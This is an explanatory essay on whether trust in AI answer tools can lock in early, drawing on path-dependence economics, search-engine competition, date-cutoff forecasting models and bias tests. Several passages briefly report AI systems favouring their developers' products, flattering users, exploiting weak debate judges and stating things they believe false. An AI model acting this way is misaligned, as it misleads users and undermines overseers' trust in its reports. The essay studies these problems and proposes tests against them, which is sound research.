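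None of this produces a reliability figure for questions without ground truth, but some indirect tests are possible. Forethought proposes checking whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a subject after talking to an AI system about related matters. If they got worse on the questions that testers could score, that would be a reason to distrust the tool on the others. An improvement would be less informative, for the same reasons that any track record on easier questions is limited evidence. Marchal and colleagues ask that a trustworthy AI agent be falsifiable as well as demonstrably competent. Where nobody can demonstrate competence, falsifiability matters more, and an answer should at least state which facts and assumptions would overturn it. An honest evaluator would record the tool's reliability on such questions as unknown rather than infer it from a high score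 in mathematics.

A source whose reliability is unknown isn't necessarily unreliable. The woman's own opinion about crabs has no track record either, so she has no good reason to rank it above the chatbot's. She can rely on the chatbot to find the shock experiment and the main objections to it, which she can check, and treat its verdict as one more untested opinion. Sometimes an untested opinion is enough to act on. If she is about to cook a crab and stunning it first takes a minute, a modest chance that it can suffer is reason enough to do it, whether that chance is 70%, as the chatbot estimated, or 40%.

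## Why early tools may keep the trust they win

The first AI tools may build a lead that is hard to overcome, which could keep people from correcting misplaced trust by switching to better ones. Economists call a process path dependent if its later state depends on early events and not only on the merits of the options. Forethought applies this idea to AI epistemic tools and calls the danger trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so a tool may stay trusted even if it doesn't deserve to be. A company with an agenda could cause this by passing off a slanted tool as neutral. Forethought thinks a more likely cause may be a mediocre tool that arrives early, gains users and then recommends itself over its rivals.

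Forethought argues that this risk exists but doesn't test the claim. Much of the relevant evidence comes from older technologies, and economists have disagreed for forty years about what it shows.

### How an early lead can decide a market

Arthur (1989) gave the idea its standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and each gets better as more people adopt it. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever is better for them at that moment. At first, buyers follow their own tastes. But if A happens to get far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the tastes of the people who prefer B, and from then on everyone picks A.

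In an early version of the model, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, treats A's lead as a random walk that goes up or down by one with each buyer and ends when it reaches a barrier on either side. Suppose that a lead of four is enough to win over the other technology's supporters. On average, only 16 buyers arrive before one technology has the market for good, and each is equally likely to win. Now suppose that A's supporters feel more strongly, so that B needs a lead of eight to win them over, while A still needs only four. The chance that A wins is

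8 / (8 + 4) = 2/3

so B still takes the whole market one time in three, although its supporters care less about it.

Arthur concluded that small events near the start can decide which technology wins, that the better one may lose, and that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand. A small subsidy can't revive the loser, and a large enough one would drive out the winner instead. One of his examples is a clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550. He also noted that both technologies can survive if they stop improving after a certain number of people have adopted them, an exception that matters for AI.

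David (1985) told the best-known story of this kind in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 because its metal arms kept jamming. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873 and finished the layout, now called QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs couldn't jam at all. Then people began to learn touch typing on Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY.

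David attributed this to three conditions. A typewriter was of little use without someone trained to use it, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists couldn't easily relearn the keys, whereas manufacturers could easily rearrange them. AI tools meet these conditions only in part. A person whose colleagues all use ChatGPT can still ask Claude a question without retraining.

### Did the worse option win?

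David believed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists switched to a layout August Dvorak had patented in 1932 and became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They suspected that Dvorak himself was involved in the Navy's tests, and cited a 1956 government test in which retraining brought no benefit. In the ergonomic studies they cite, Dvorak's layout is about 2 to 6% faster.

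Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, concludes that QWERTY could still owe its position to early events. An accident can decide between two options that are almost equally good. Such an accident would support Arthur's model of how a market settles, but it wouldn't show that people are stuck with something much worse.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that writers often blur this distinction. They accept that early choices last and that some look like mistakes once people know more. But they call this a market failure only if people stay with a worse option when somebody knows of a better one and could feasibly bring about the switch. They expect this to be rare, because the owner of the better option can profit by paying people to adopt it early. In an example of Arthur's, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B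 becomes better once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if 100 people will adopt one of them, A's owner could afford to spend up to 1,450 to attract them and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner should win.

They also describe how the early leader in video recorders lost. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 and could record for four hours to Betamax's two. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax.

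In laboratory experiments, people sometimes coordinate on the better of two platforms, but small details can prevent it. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when they raised the payoffs for some combinations of choices that players should have no reason to settle on, the result disappeared, although the same platform was still the better one.

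These objections carry less weight for tools that answer hard-to-verify questions. Buyers could see that VHS recorded for longer, four hours rather than two, and its makers could advertise that. AI companies do subsidise early users, mostly by offering their chatbots for free, but a company can't advertise that its chatbot is better on questions about consciousness if neither it nor its customers can tell. In that case, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that nobody has made an avoidable mistake, since nobody knew of a better choice. But the users would still be misinformed, and people might have been able to find out more about the tools before everyone had chosen one.

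### How big a head start a worse tool needs

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why verification matters so much. Suppose that a newcomer values each tool at

perceived quality + r × share of users

where r is the weight she gives to popularity. A rival is better than the established tool by d, but she can see only a fraction w of that lead. If the established tool has a share x of users and the rival has the rest, she picks the established one when

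r × x > w × d + r × (1 − x)

which is the same as

x > 1/2 + w × d / (2r)

When the better tool has a quality lead of 0.2 and popularity has a weight of 0.5, the worse tool keeps winning newcomers if it already has more than 70% of users. This assumes newcomers can see the full quality lead. If they can see only a quarter of it, the worse tool needs just over 55% of users.

Suppose the worse tool has 600 of 1,000 users, its rival has a true lead of 0.2 in quality, and 200 newcomers arrive each year. If newcomers can see the rival's whole lead, they all join the rival, and the worse tool's share falls to 50% in a year. If they can see only a quarter of the lead, they all join the worse tool, and its share rises to 67%. In that case, a true lead of 0.4 would have been enough for the rival to attract the newcomers at the start, but a year later it would need 0.67.

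For ibuprofen, w may be close to 1, because pharmacists and testers can catch a tool's mistakes and publicise them, but for crabs it could be close to zero. The result also depends on r, the weight people give to popularity, and it is less obvious why that should be large. If r were only 0.05, no head start would protect the worse tool, even if three-quarters of the better tool's advantage were hidden.

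It deserves weight partly because popularity can look like evidence of quality. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 with more than 14,000 people, who listened to unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. Some could see how often earlier participants in their group had downloaded each song. The hits were bigger in those groups than among people who couldn't see the counts, and different groups produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. People who can't judge an answer about consciousness may well go by what others use, so a hard-to-verify question can lower w and raise r at once.

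The model leaves out existing users, who might also switch, depending on how the tool reaches them and what they have invested in it.

### Defaults and the case of Google Search

Web search is the closest precedent, because people use it to find facts and one company has dominated it for two decades. *Does it matter which search engine is used?* (2017) describes a German experiment in which 64 people could use any search tool, and all of them used Google. It also found that Bing returned a large share of relevant results, but they weren't better than Google's by enough to give anyone a reason to switch. When Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing early in 2023, ahead of Google, it didn't appear to win many users from Google. *Market or Markets?* (2024) offers three possible reasons: people keep their default settings, excitement about AI faded, or old habits are hard to break.

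Hunt Allcott and colleagues separated some of these explanations in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment with desktop users. When Google users had to choose between search engines, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, after which those users thought better of it and 33% chose to keep using it once the payments ended. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back. In the researchers' model, Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if users had accurate beliefs about its quality and faced no obstacles to switching.

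Much of Google's lead therefore seems to reflect real preference, since two-thirds of those who tried Bing went back. But a good part of it came from people who had never found out that they would like Bing. In the model, two weeks of use raised w because people can usually tell whether a search has found what they wanted. After two weeks with a more truthful chatbot, the woman would have learned very little about which chatbot is right about crabs or her city's rents.

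American courts have been trying to undo some of Google's advantage. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Google spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021. In September 2025 Mehta barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement, in part because AI chatbots had become a competitive threat. He later limited default deals to one year at a time. Both sides appealed in early 2026, so the terms could still change.

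If chatbot users behave like the people in Allcott's experiment, a menu of alternatives will do little, and yearly deals will help only if a rival wins one and people use its product. The ruling also concerns competition, so a rival could win the default by offering Apple more money, whether or not its answers were more accurate.

### What users and tools learn about each other

A chatbot can become more useful to a person the longer she uses it, whereas a search engine works about as well for a new user as for a long-time one. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations. If a user has told it which tablets she takes, it can warn her about ibuprofen without her having to mention them again. A new chatbot would have to ask, and might give a worse answer at first even if it were the better tool. Some companies let people import what another chatbot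 has stored about them, which makes switching easier.

First impressions also last, though they don't always favour the early tool. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2020) gave experts and novices an AI system that made its mistakes either early or late. Experts who saw the mistakes early trusted it less throughout, while experts who saw it do well at first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on it too much because they didn't recognise its mistakes. In a second experiment, in 2021, people used an AI system to check kitchen videos for rule-breaking. People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it.

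Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) used a betting game in which people decided how much to stake on an AI's answers. A few confident but wrong answers damaged people's trust, which recovered very slowly. This fits earlier evidence that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

These experiments count against trust lock-in where users can see mistakes, because a mediocre early tool will make its worst mistakes in public and may never regain the trust it loses. But they suggest that trust can lock in where mistakes are hidden. Everyone is a novice about whether crabs are conscious, so a tool that is wrong about it makes as good a first impression as one that is right. A later, more careful tool may even make a worse impression if it answers "nobody knows" to people used to confident answers.

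Forethought's concern about tools that recommend themselves has some support. As described earlier, AI judges tend to favour their own output. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested models from five leading companies for manipulative behaviour and concluded that some favoured their developers' products. This falls well short of showing that such advice keeps people from leaving. Someone who asks a chatbot which chatbot is best can see its conflict of interest, but the conflict is harder to notice when she asks which source to believe about rents and the chatbot dismisses a report because a rival's system wrote it.

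Early tools may also teach people what an AI answer should be like. Forethought argues that the behavior of early systems will shape what users expect, and therefore which later systems can find a market. Something like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many people missed the older model's warmer manner that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The same model had been flattering its users that April. But by the time OpenAI retired it in February 2026, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most people had adapted to a new style within six months.

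### Answers that come back as training data

An early tool can influence its successors even if everyone stops using it. People post its answers online and repeat its opinions in their own words, and developers then train new models on that text. Forethought thinks this feedback loop is tighter than it was for earlier information technologies, and that inaccurate models therefore make inaccurate successors more likely.

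In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues propose that people and AI learn from each other, and that each side treats the other's opinion as new evidence even though it partly repeats that side's own. In their mathematical model, a community that trusts its AI moderately, and whose AI trusts it in turn, is bound to end up locked into a false belief.

A cruder example shows how an echo can grow. Suppose people think a claim is 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An AI system trained on their writing gives the same odds. If people take its answer as independent confirmation, they multiply the two and arrive at 2.25 to 1. Developers train the next model on the new opinion, and the same thing happens again. The odds go

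1.5 → 2.25 → 5.1 → 25.6 → 657

so after four rounds people are 99.8% sure of something for which they have no more evidence than when they started. Had opinion begun at 40%, they would have become equally sure that the claim was false. By the fourth round, someone with strong new evidence against the claim would hardly change anyone's mind, although the same evidence would have decided the matter at the start.

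Real people don't trust AI that completely, and they also learn from other sources. Qiu's team looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from a website that offered free access in exchange for the logs. The range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new GPT versions, and it stayed lower. The researchers call this the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

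It is weak evidence for lock-in. The people who use a free chat website may change from month to month, and a new version can attract different users or tasks. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that people hold false beliefs, because their views would also converge if they were all learning the truth. And the paper leaves open how much the loop would weaken if people used AI to explore unfamiliar ideas.

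Research on training is more reassuring about one part of the loop. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output get worse and lose the rarer patterns they had learned. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the new text to it. But keeping the original data doesn't remove a slant from the new text, and for crabs, the old human text contains no settled answer that could correct it.

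### Whether a bad start corrects itself

Finnveden thinks that people with poor tools may not recognise better ones. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he writes that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but someone with a poor sense of which methods are truth-seeking can't see it clearly. In *Project ideas* (2024), also published by Forethought, he adds that the problem is worse in philosophy and ethics, where a person who has reasoned her way to a bad position may also have adopted standards by which it looks good.

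His second argument is that institutions need years to build a reputation, so one that fills a niche early may have a semi-permanent advantage. This is the most ordinary of his reasons, and it applies equally to tools that deserve their reputation.

Finnveden also argues that people will find it easiest to agree on a method before they know its results. Landlords and tenants might agree today to let the city consult a well-tested AI forecaster on rents, because both expect its forecasts to support their side. Once those forecasts count against the rent cap, the tenants' groups have a reason to call it unreliable. If he is right, a city that waits for better tools may find that nobody can agree to use them.

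Some people may even ask for lock-in. Finnveden expects AI assistants to select much of what people read, and a person could ask hers to shield her from views she finds reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct, but she would never come across the arguments for them. He suggests that in the past, people who were badly wrong about the world tended to lose influence. If AI systems make the decisions that keep someone rich or powerful, that person can go on being wrong without losing influence.

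Finnveden considers the case for path dependence less solid than the case that AI will matter for what people believe. He can imagine both a good and a bad future, but admits that this might reflect only his own ignorance.

Forethought's later essay on how AI could improve or damage public understanding covers what could drive a bad trend and what could stop it. It cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of good methods leading to better ones, and cults as an example of bad methods leading to worse ones. Cults often make members cut off friends who ask questions, and Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy.

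Several things have usually stopped such spirals. Distorting what a whole society believes takes many willing helpers, and the more someone distorts, the more people turn against them. People who lose trust in their sources also invent new ways to check what is true. Reality and the views of other countries limit how far beliefs can drift. Forethought thinks AI could weaken these limits, because automated labour can replace the willing helpers and people may adapt too slowly.

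Cheap labour also helps the people who check claims, so it doesn't obviously favour a downward spiral. Forethought accepts this in part. In one of its sketches, people start using software that traces where a claim came from and highlights manipulative language. Politicians respond with subtler language, but the public is still better off because a claim's origin is hard to fake. Tracing origins would help with the planted pages described earlier. It would help much less with a question on which honest, well-sourced arguments support both sides, so the checks on a downward spiral seem weakest for the questions that are hardest to verify.

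### How often people switch

The frontier of AI is very different from the typewriter industry of 1900. Epoch AI counts 17 changes in the lead in AI capability from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. No company has been able to rely on an early technical lead, so some of the advantage Arthur described, in which a technology improves because people adopt it, must be small or easy for rivals to match.

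But ChatGPT remained the most widely used chatbot throughout that period. Most people evidently don't switch each time another company takes the lead, and they may have good reason not to. When the best model is only slightly better and another will overtake it in seven weeks, switching isn't worth the trouble. The capability lead is also a poor guide to which tool deserves trust, because it is measured mostly with tests that somebody can score.

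ChatGPT's position has nevertheless weakened. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites at 87% in January 2025 and about 65% a year later. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to about 22%. These figures exclude phone apps and AI built into other products, so they are only a rough guide to which chatbots people use. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey also ranks ChatGPT first and Gemini second.

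In the model above, a tool with 87% of users would have kept winning every new user. ChatGPT didn't, which suggests that popularity matters less when people choose a general chatbot than it does in the model. Google's older advantage, its ability to promote Gemini through Android phones and its search engine, may also have outweighed ChatGPT's head start.

Trying a new chatbot takes little effort. In January 2025, the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within about a week of the company releasing a new model. Many people also seem to use more than one chatbot. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the shares of people who use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude each week add up to 76%, so some people must use several unless 76% of people use at least one of the four every week. Someone with two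 chatbots on her phone can move most of her questions from one to the other without ever deciding to switch.

These figures don't show why people switch tools. They may switch for better pictures, a lower price or a chatbot that came with their phone, and nobody has measured how many switch because another tool is more truthful. Customers who switch for other reasons put no pressure on a company to correct its answers about consciousness or rent control.

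A fault that competing companies share can also persist when customers switch between them. If several leading chatbots flatter their users because their developers all train on people's approval, someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini will still get the flattery she has come to expect. Arthur's clockmakers competed too, but after about 1550 a customer who switched clockmakers still got a clock whose hands turned clockwise.

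## Which bottlenecks can be worked on early

Competition between chatbots does little to make them more truthful, so somebody has to work on that directly. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden decide which parts of the work should start now by considering what will be in short supply once AI systems do most of the building.

### What becomes scarce

On their account, AI epistemic tools around 2024 were limited mainly by the quality of the models. By 2026 the models were good enough for many useful tools, and the main limit was that few people had put serious effort into building them. As AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with a large computing budget will be able to buy that effort. Progress will then depend on computing power, on whether people adopt and trust the tools, and on having ground truth to tell good tools from bad ones.

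Forethought bases this on judgement rather than measurements, and outside evidence supports some steps better than others. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues showed how much development effort can add to existing models by giving GPT-4 news searches, carefully tested prompts and extra training in forecasting. On questions from forecasting sites, these additions closed about half of the gap between the best model without them and the human crowd. The Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.208 for that model, 0.179 for the full system and 0.149 for the crowd.

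In the shadow evaluations, AI agents combined excellent engineering with poor research judgement, as one would expect if AI makes development easier before it makes good judgement easier.

Human judgement could then hold everything else up. Suppose a tool takes 90 days of development and 10 days of experts judging its answers. If AI makes development 30 times faster, the project takes

90 / 30 + 10 = 13 days

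and the experts' share of that time rises from 10% to 77%. Even instant development would save only three more days.

The case for computing power as a bottleneck is weaker. Forethought estimates that some of these tools would cost only cents per social media post to run. Training specialised models and running thousands of automated experiments would cost far more, so computing budgets will probably determine who has the best tools, but not whether useful ones exist. That could still matter a great deal. Forethought worries that whoever has the best forecasts could use them to gain money or power, then use that to get even better forecasts.

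### Forecasting with models that stop at a date

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden apply their analysis to three kinds of tool and find forecasting the easiest. Forecasts can be checked against events, a public track record can build trust, and companies already want to invest. They also mention a distant problem, that a very trusted forecast can change what it predicts. If everyone believed an AI forecaster that gave a bank a 60% chance of failing, depositors would withdraw their money and the bank would fail.

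They think the most useful early investment in forecasting is data, including models trained only on text from before a set date. A model trained on nothing written after 1913 could forecast the next thirty years, and a tester could score its forecasts immediately. Finnveden wants researchers to use such models to test whether, for example, arguments from analogy tend to produce good long-range forecasts, and then teach current systems to reason in the ways that worked. He would like models trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years.

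In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most careful attempts so far. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. The text contains about 54 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the model was trained on it about two and a half times over. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the training took about a fiftieth of the computation used for GPT-3 in 2020.

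Keeping modern text and ideas out of the model was difficult. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, which the team had to remove. Developers also usually use examples written by modern people or AI systems to teach a model to answer questions, which would introduce modern ideas. The team instead took the answers from historical documents and allowed only words that appeared in the source passage, plus a short list of common ones such as "the".

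Some information from after the cutoff still reached the model. The team asked it about 1,744 historical events, of which 1,168 happened after the cutoff. Under loose scoring, which didn't require the right year, one version's answers showed some knowledge of 20.3% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones. Leaked answers included ones about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to library catalogues, which can date every volume of a journal by the year of the first one.

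The leak is probably larger than 0.6%, because a model that recalls only a fifth of what it was supposed to learn will also fail to recall most of what leaked. If it recalls both at the same rate, about 3% of the later events leaked into its training data. The true figure would be lower than 3% if some of the loosely scored answers were lucky guesses, as they may have been. A 3% leak could still account for up to three of the five percentage points between forecasters who are right 80% and 85% of the time.

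The model is also weak. On a test of hard school science questions, most with four options, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right, hardly better than guessing. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 51.6%. Modern wording explains some of the difference. When the researchers rewrote a common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and the modern models' scores fell. Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text up to 1930, got 35.6% of the science questions right, but Luo and colleagues note that it could name the American president of 1936.

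Models with recent cutoffs have much more text to learn from. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of small models with a separate cutoff for each year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) offer chat models with yearly cutoffs, mainly for finance research, in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They describe their models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound, the part of a forecast's success that remains once leaks of later information are removed. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest model in such yearly series has 4 billion parameters.

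Researchers have shown that they can build models trained only on text from before a cutoff date, but models with very early cutoffs are too weak to reveal much about good reasoning. Luo and colleagues suggest using their model for retrospective forecasting but have not yet tried it. Even a better model's errors would cluster, because so many questions about 1913 to 1943 depend on the same two world wars and depression. Testers could get more evidence from the past by training models with many different cutoffs.

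Finnveden proposes a way to do that with a single large model. A developer would train it on text in date order and save a copy after each year's text. Nobody knows whether this would make the model worse, and a company has to choose the order before an expensive training run begins, so small trials now would be valuable. Someone also has to date the text, for instance by checking whether a web page appears in older snapshots of the web. Dating a page too early would give some copies of the model information from after their cutoff year, while dating it too late is harmless because it only withholds a little text.

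### Expert judgement for questions without answers

Conceptual research, which includes the question about crabs, has no outcomes to wait for. Forethought therefore suggests collecting examples of good human judgement now, such as wise decisions, and recording how researchers discuss problems. AI can't speed this up much, because people make these judgements and have these discussions at their own pace. If a developer in 2030 wants five years of research discussions to learn from, someone has to start recording soon.

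Having people rate arguments can be inexpensive. A rater who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,461 arguments in Cooper and colleagues' set would get through them once in about six working weeks. It is harder to find raters whose judgement is worth copying than to find the money to pay them.

The strongest objection is that a model trained on these judgements will also learn the experts' shared mistakes. Collectors can reduce this risk by recruiting raters from rival schools of thought, recording their disagreements instead of averaging them, and asking each rater again after she has heard the best objection to her view. A record of which arguments changed an expert's mind would be more useful than her first verdict alone, though it wouldn't establish that her new view was better.

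Forethought also suggests looking for ways AI could produce its own training data by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way in 2017. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. In an argument about crabs, a judge would have to decide who won, and models trained in debate have already learned to exploit a weak judge.

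Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want people to study such loops early, because a model may be able to learn a lot from the right loop before it could design one itself. But this is also the most dangerous item on their list, so researchers need ways to detect a loop with a slightly wrong target before they look for a stronger loop.

Experiments on people are safer and just as urgent. Finnveden wants to find out which kinds of argument and conversation with AI lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. One group would try to make an AI adviser that is as helpful as possible for forecasting the coming year, and another would try to make one that is subtly misleading. If people can't detect the misleading adviser in one-year forecasts, they are unlikely to detect one that advises them about the next thirty years. Researchers can train a model without recent news at any time, but they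 can't make people forget what has happened, so each year without such experiments is a lost chance to collect data.

### Tests for bias and evasion

In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers about 5,000 made-up résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names. Comparing the two groups revealed a bias that no single employer's decision could have proved.

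Forethought proposes testing chatbots in the same way, as part of a public set of what it calls epistemic virtue evals. A tester describes a safety failure at an AI company, asks how serious it was, and then changes only the company's name. If a chatbot consistently rates the failure as less serious when its own developer is named, it is biased, and the tester can establish this without knowing how serious the failure really was. Changing the user's apparent opinion tests for sycophancy. The set would also measure calibration, penalise hedging that obscures what the model is claiming, and include a "pedantic mode" for precision, in which a program would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources.

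Some tests of political even-handedness already exist. In November 2025 Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of political requests, such as one asking for an argument for a policy and another asking for an argument against it. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Llama 4. Because Anthropic also used Claude as the main grader, outsiders needed to repeat the test, and its publication allowed them to do so. Running a few thousand questions costs little. Most of the effort goes into writing pairs that differ in only one respect.

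Equal treatment can also be wrong. A chatbot that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would score perfectly on balance but mislead people about the evidence. Flip tests therefore work best when the changed detail should make no difference, like the name of the company. They also can't detect a mistake that affects both versions. A chatbot that is overconfident about crabs will be just as overconfident whichever company the question names.

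Tests for lying and methods for making models honest have a related limit: they can help with a model that conceals what it knows, but not with one whose training has slanted its beliefs. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, collected models that state things they believe to be false and compared ways of making them honest. The best methods they studied were training on general examples of avoiding deception and prompts that encourage honesty.

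Developers will also train their models to do well on any popular test. Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time, but this would make it harder to compare scores from different years. To keep scores comparable, evaluators could keep one part of the test fixed and secret and replace the rest.

### Scores for public figures

For tools that track misinformation, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry most about trust lock-in. A tool that most people trust to settle what is true has enormous influence, including over elections. Building a good one currently takes editors and subject experts, whom responsible organisations are more likely to have. As AI takes over that work, a propaganda office with enough money could build an equally polished tool.

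One proposal in Forethought's sketches would score politicians, commentators and companies on their past statements. Software would collect their public statements and sort the claims in them into factual claims, predictions and promises. AI would then compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what was done. Readers would see a separate score for each kind of claim and could open the evidence behind it. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people changing what they say once they know they are being scored.

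Such scores would probably tell people something new. Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political and economic experts, and reported in 2005 that those most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their colleagues. The fact-checking site PolitiFact tracked more than 500 of Barack Obama's campaign promises by hand and judged a little under half of them kept. But fact-checkers usually choose doubtful statements to examine, so their tallies can't measure how often a politician is right, whereas software could sample from everything the politician says.

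Scoring someone's reliability would need a large sample. If 80 of 100 sampled claims hold up, the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. But readers need scores by topic, because someone can be reliable about trade and careless about medicine. If the 100 claims are split evenly across ten topics, the margin for a single topic is about 25 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. A margin of five points would take about 250 claims per topic.

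Forethought gives rough estimates of what its tools would cost at the AI prices of late 2025:

| Tool | What AI would do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context notes | Check one short post and write a note if it needs one | $0.01 to $0.10 |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark misleading passages in an hour's reading | At least $1, perhaps hundreds |
| Reliability tracking | Assess one person's record | Cents to hundreds of dollars |

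The estimate for rhetoric highlighting assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on a page, and that the software makes five requests of 1,000 tokens for each sentence:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens

At the prices used in the estimate for context notes, that comes to between $30 and $300. Few people would pay this for an hour of reading, but the software has to process each page only once. Processing a page would cost $1 to $10, which is at most a tenth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it. These tools therefore make most sense for popular texts, and a publisher or platform is better placed to pay for them than a reader.

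Early versions of several tools exist besides the AI-written notes on X. RoastMyPost, from the non-profit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, uses AI to check blog posts for factual errors, wrong arithmetic and fallacies. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, ran a twelve-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning, where participants built prototypes. Forethought says early reliability trackers exist too, but doesn't name any. A prototype can show that a tool is feasible, which seems likely anyway, but not that people will use it. Most people won't look up a politician's reliability score, so Forethought suggests building the tools into websites they already visit or selling them to journalists and investors.

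Commentators can improve their scores by predicting only what everybody expects, or by deleting claims that turned out badly. Forethought would counter this by also tracking how interesting their claims are and which ones they delete. It hopes that a transparent method would help protect the scorers from lawsuits. Disputed facts are a harder problem. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, but then the same politician might score 90% for one reader and 40% for another, with each score reflecting what that reader already believed.

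### Records that outsiders can inspect

A tool's score or answer is easier to trust if doubters can see how the tool arrived at it. X already publishes the algorithm and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Forethought imagines something similar for any claim, with a chain of links back to the original data and an assessment of each link. Forethought sees no clear technical obstacle, but the system would be complicated and useful mainly once it covered a lot of material. Builders could start with smaller pieces, such as a button that checks whether a cited paper supports a claim.

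Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents keep such records as they work. Each agent would carry an identity that other systems can verify, including its developer and version. When one agent asked another a question, both would log the request, the answer, the sources and how much weight each source received. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs and keep its own log.

Even with a log, an agent's stated reasons may have had no influence on its answer. Marchal and colleagues hope that research into the inner workings of models will eventually let auditors check the real process. They also warn that detailed identity records could help governments and companies watch people, and that the scheme would have large gaps if major developers stayed out.

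For the ibuprofen question, a good record would lead the woman to the current leaflet. For the rent question, it could show that a chatbot had relied on three reports from one landlords' association. Such records can't settle which values should decide the rent question, but they make it much harder to make that choice without anyone noticing.

### Who would judge the judges

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for what AI systems say and institutions to enforce them. Under these standards, an AI system should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of its time should have been able to recognise as very likely false. One kind of institution would test and certify systems before release, and another would investigate complaints about particular statements afterwards. Judges would not have to prove what a system believed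 or intended, and the standard would rise as AI improved.

A chatbot would clearly be negligent if it told the woman her tablets were safe when any comparable system would have found the warning in the leaflet. It would also be negligent if it said scientists had proved that crabs are conscious, because competent systems can identify the question as open. But if it said that crabs are probably conscious, no judge could call that very likely false. So on hard-to-verify questions, the standard can penalise false certainty but not the answer itself. It would also excuse a mistake that every leading system makes, since none of them could be expected to detect it.

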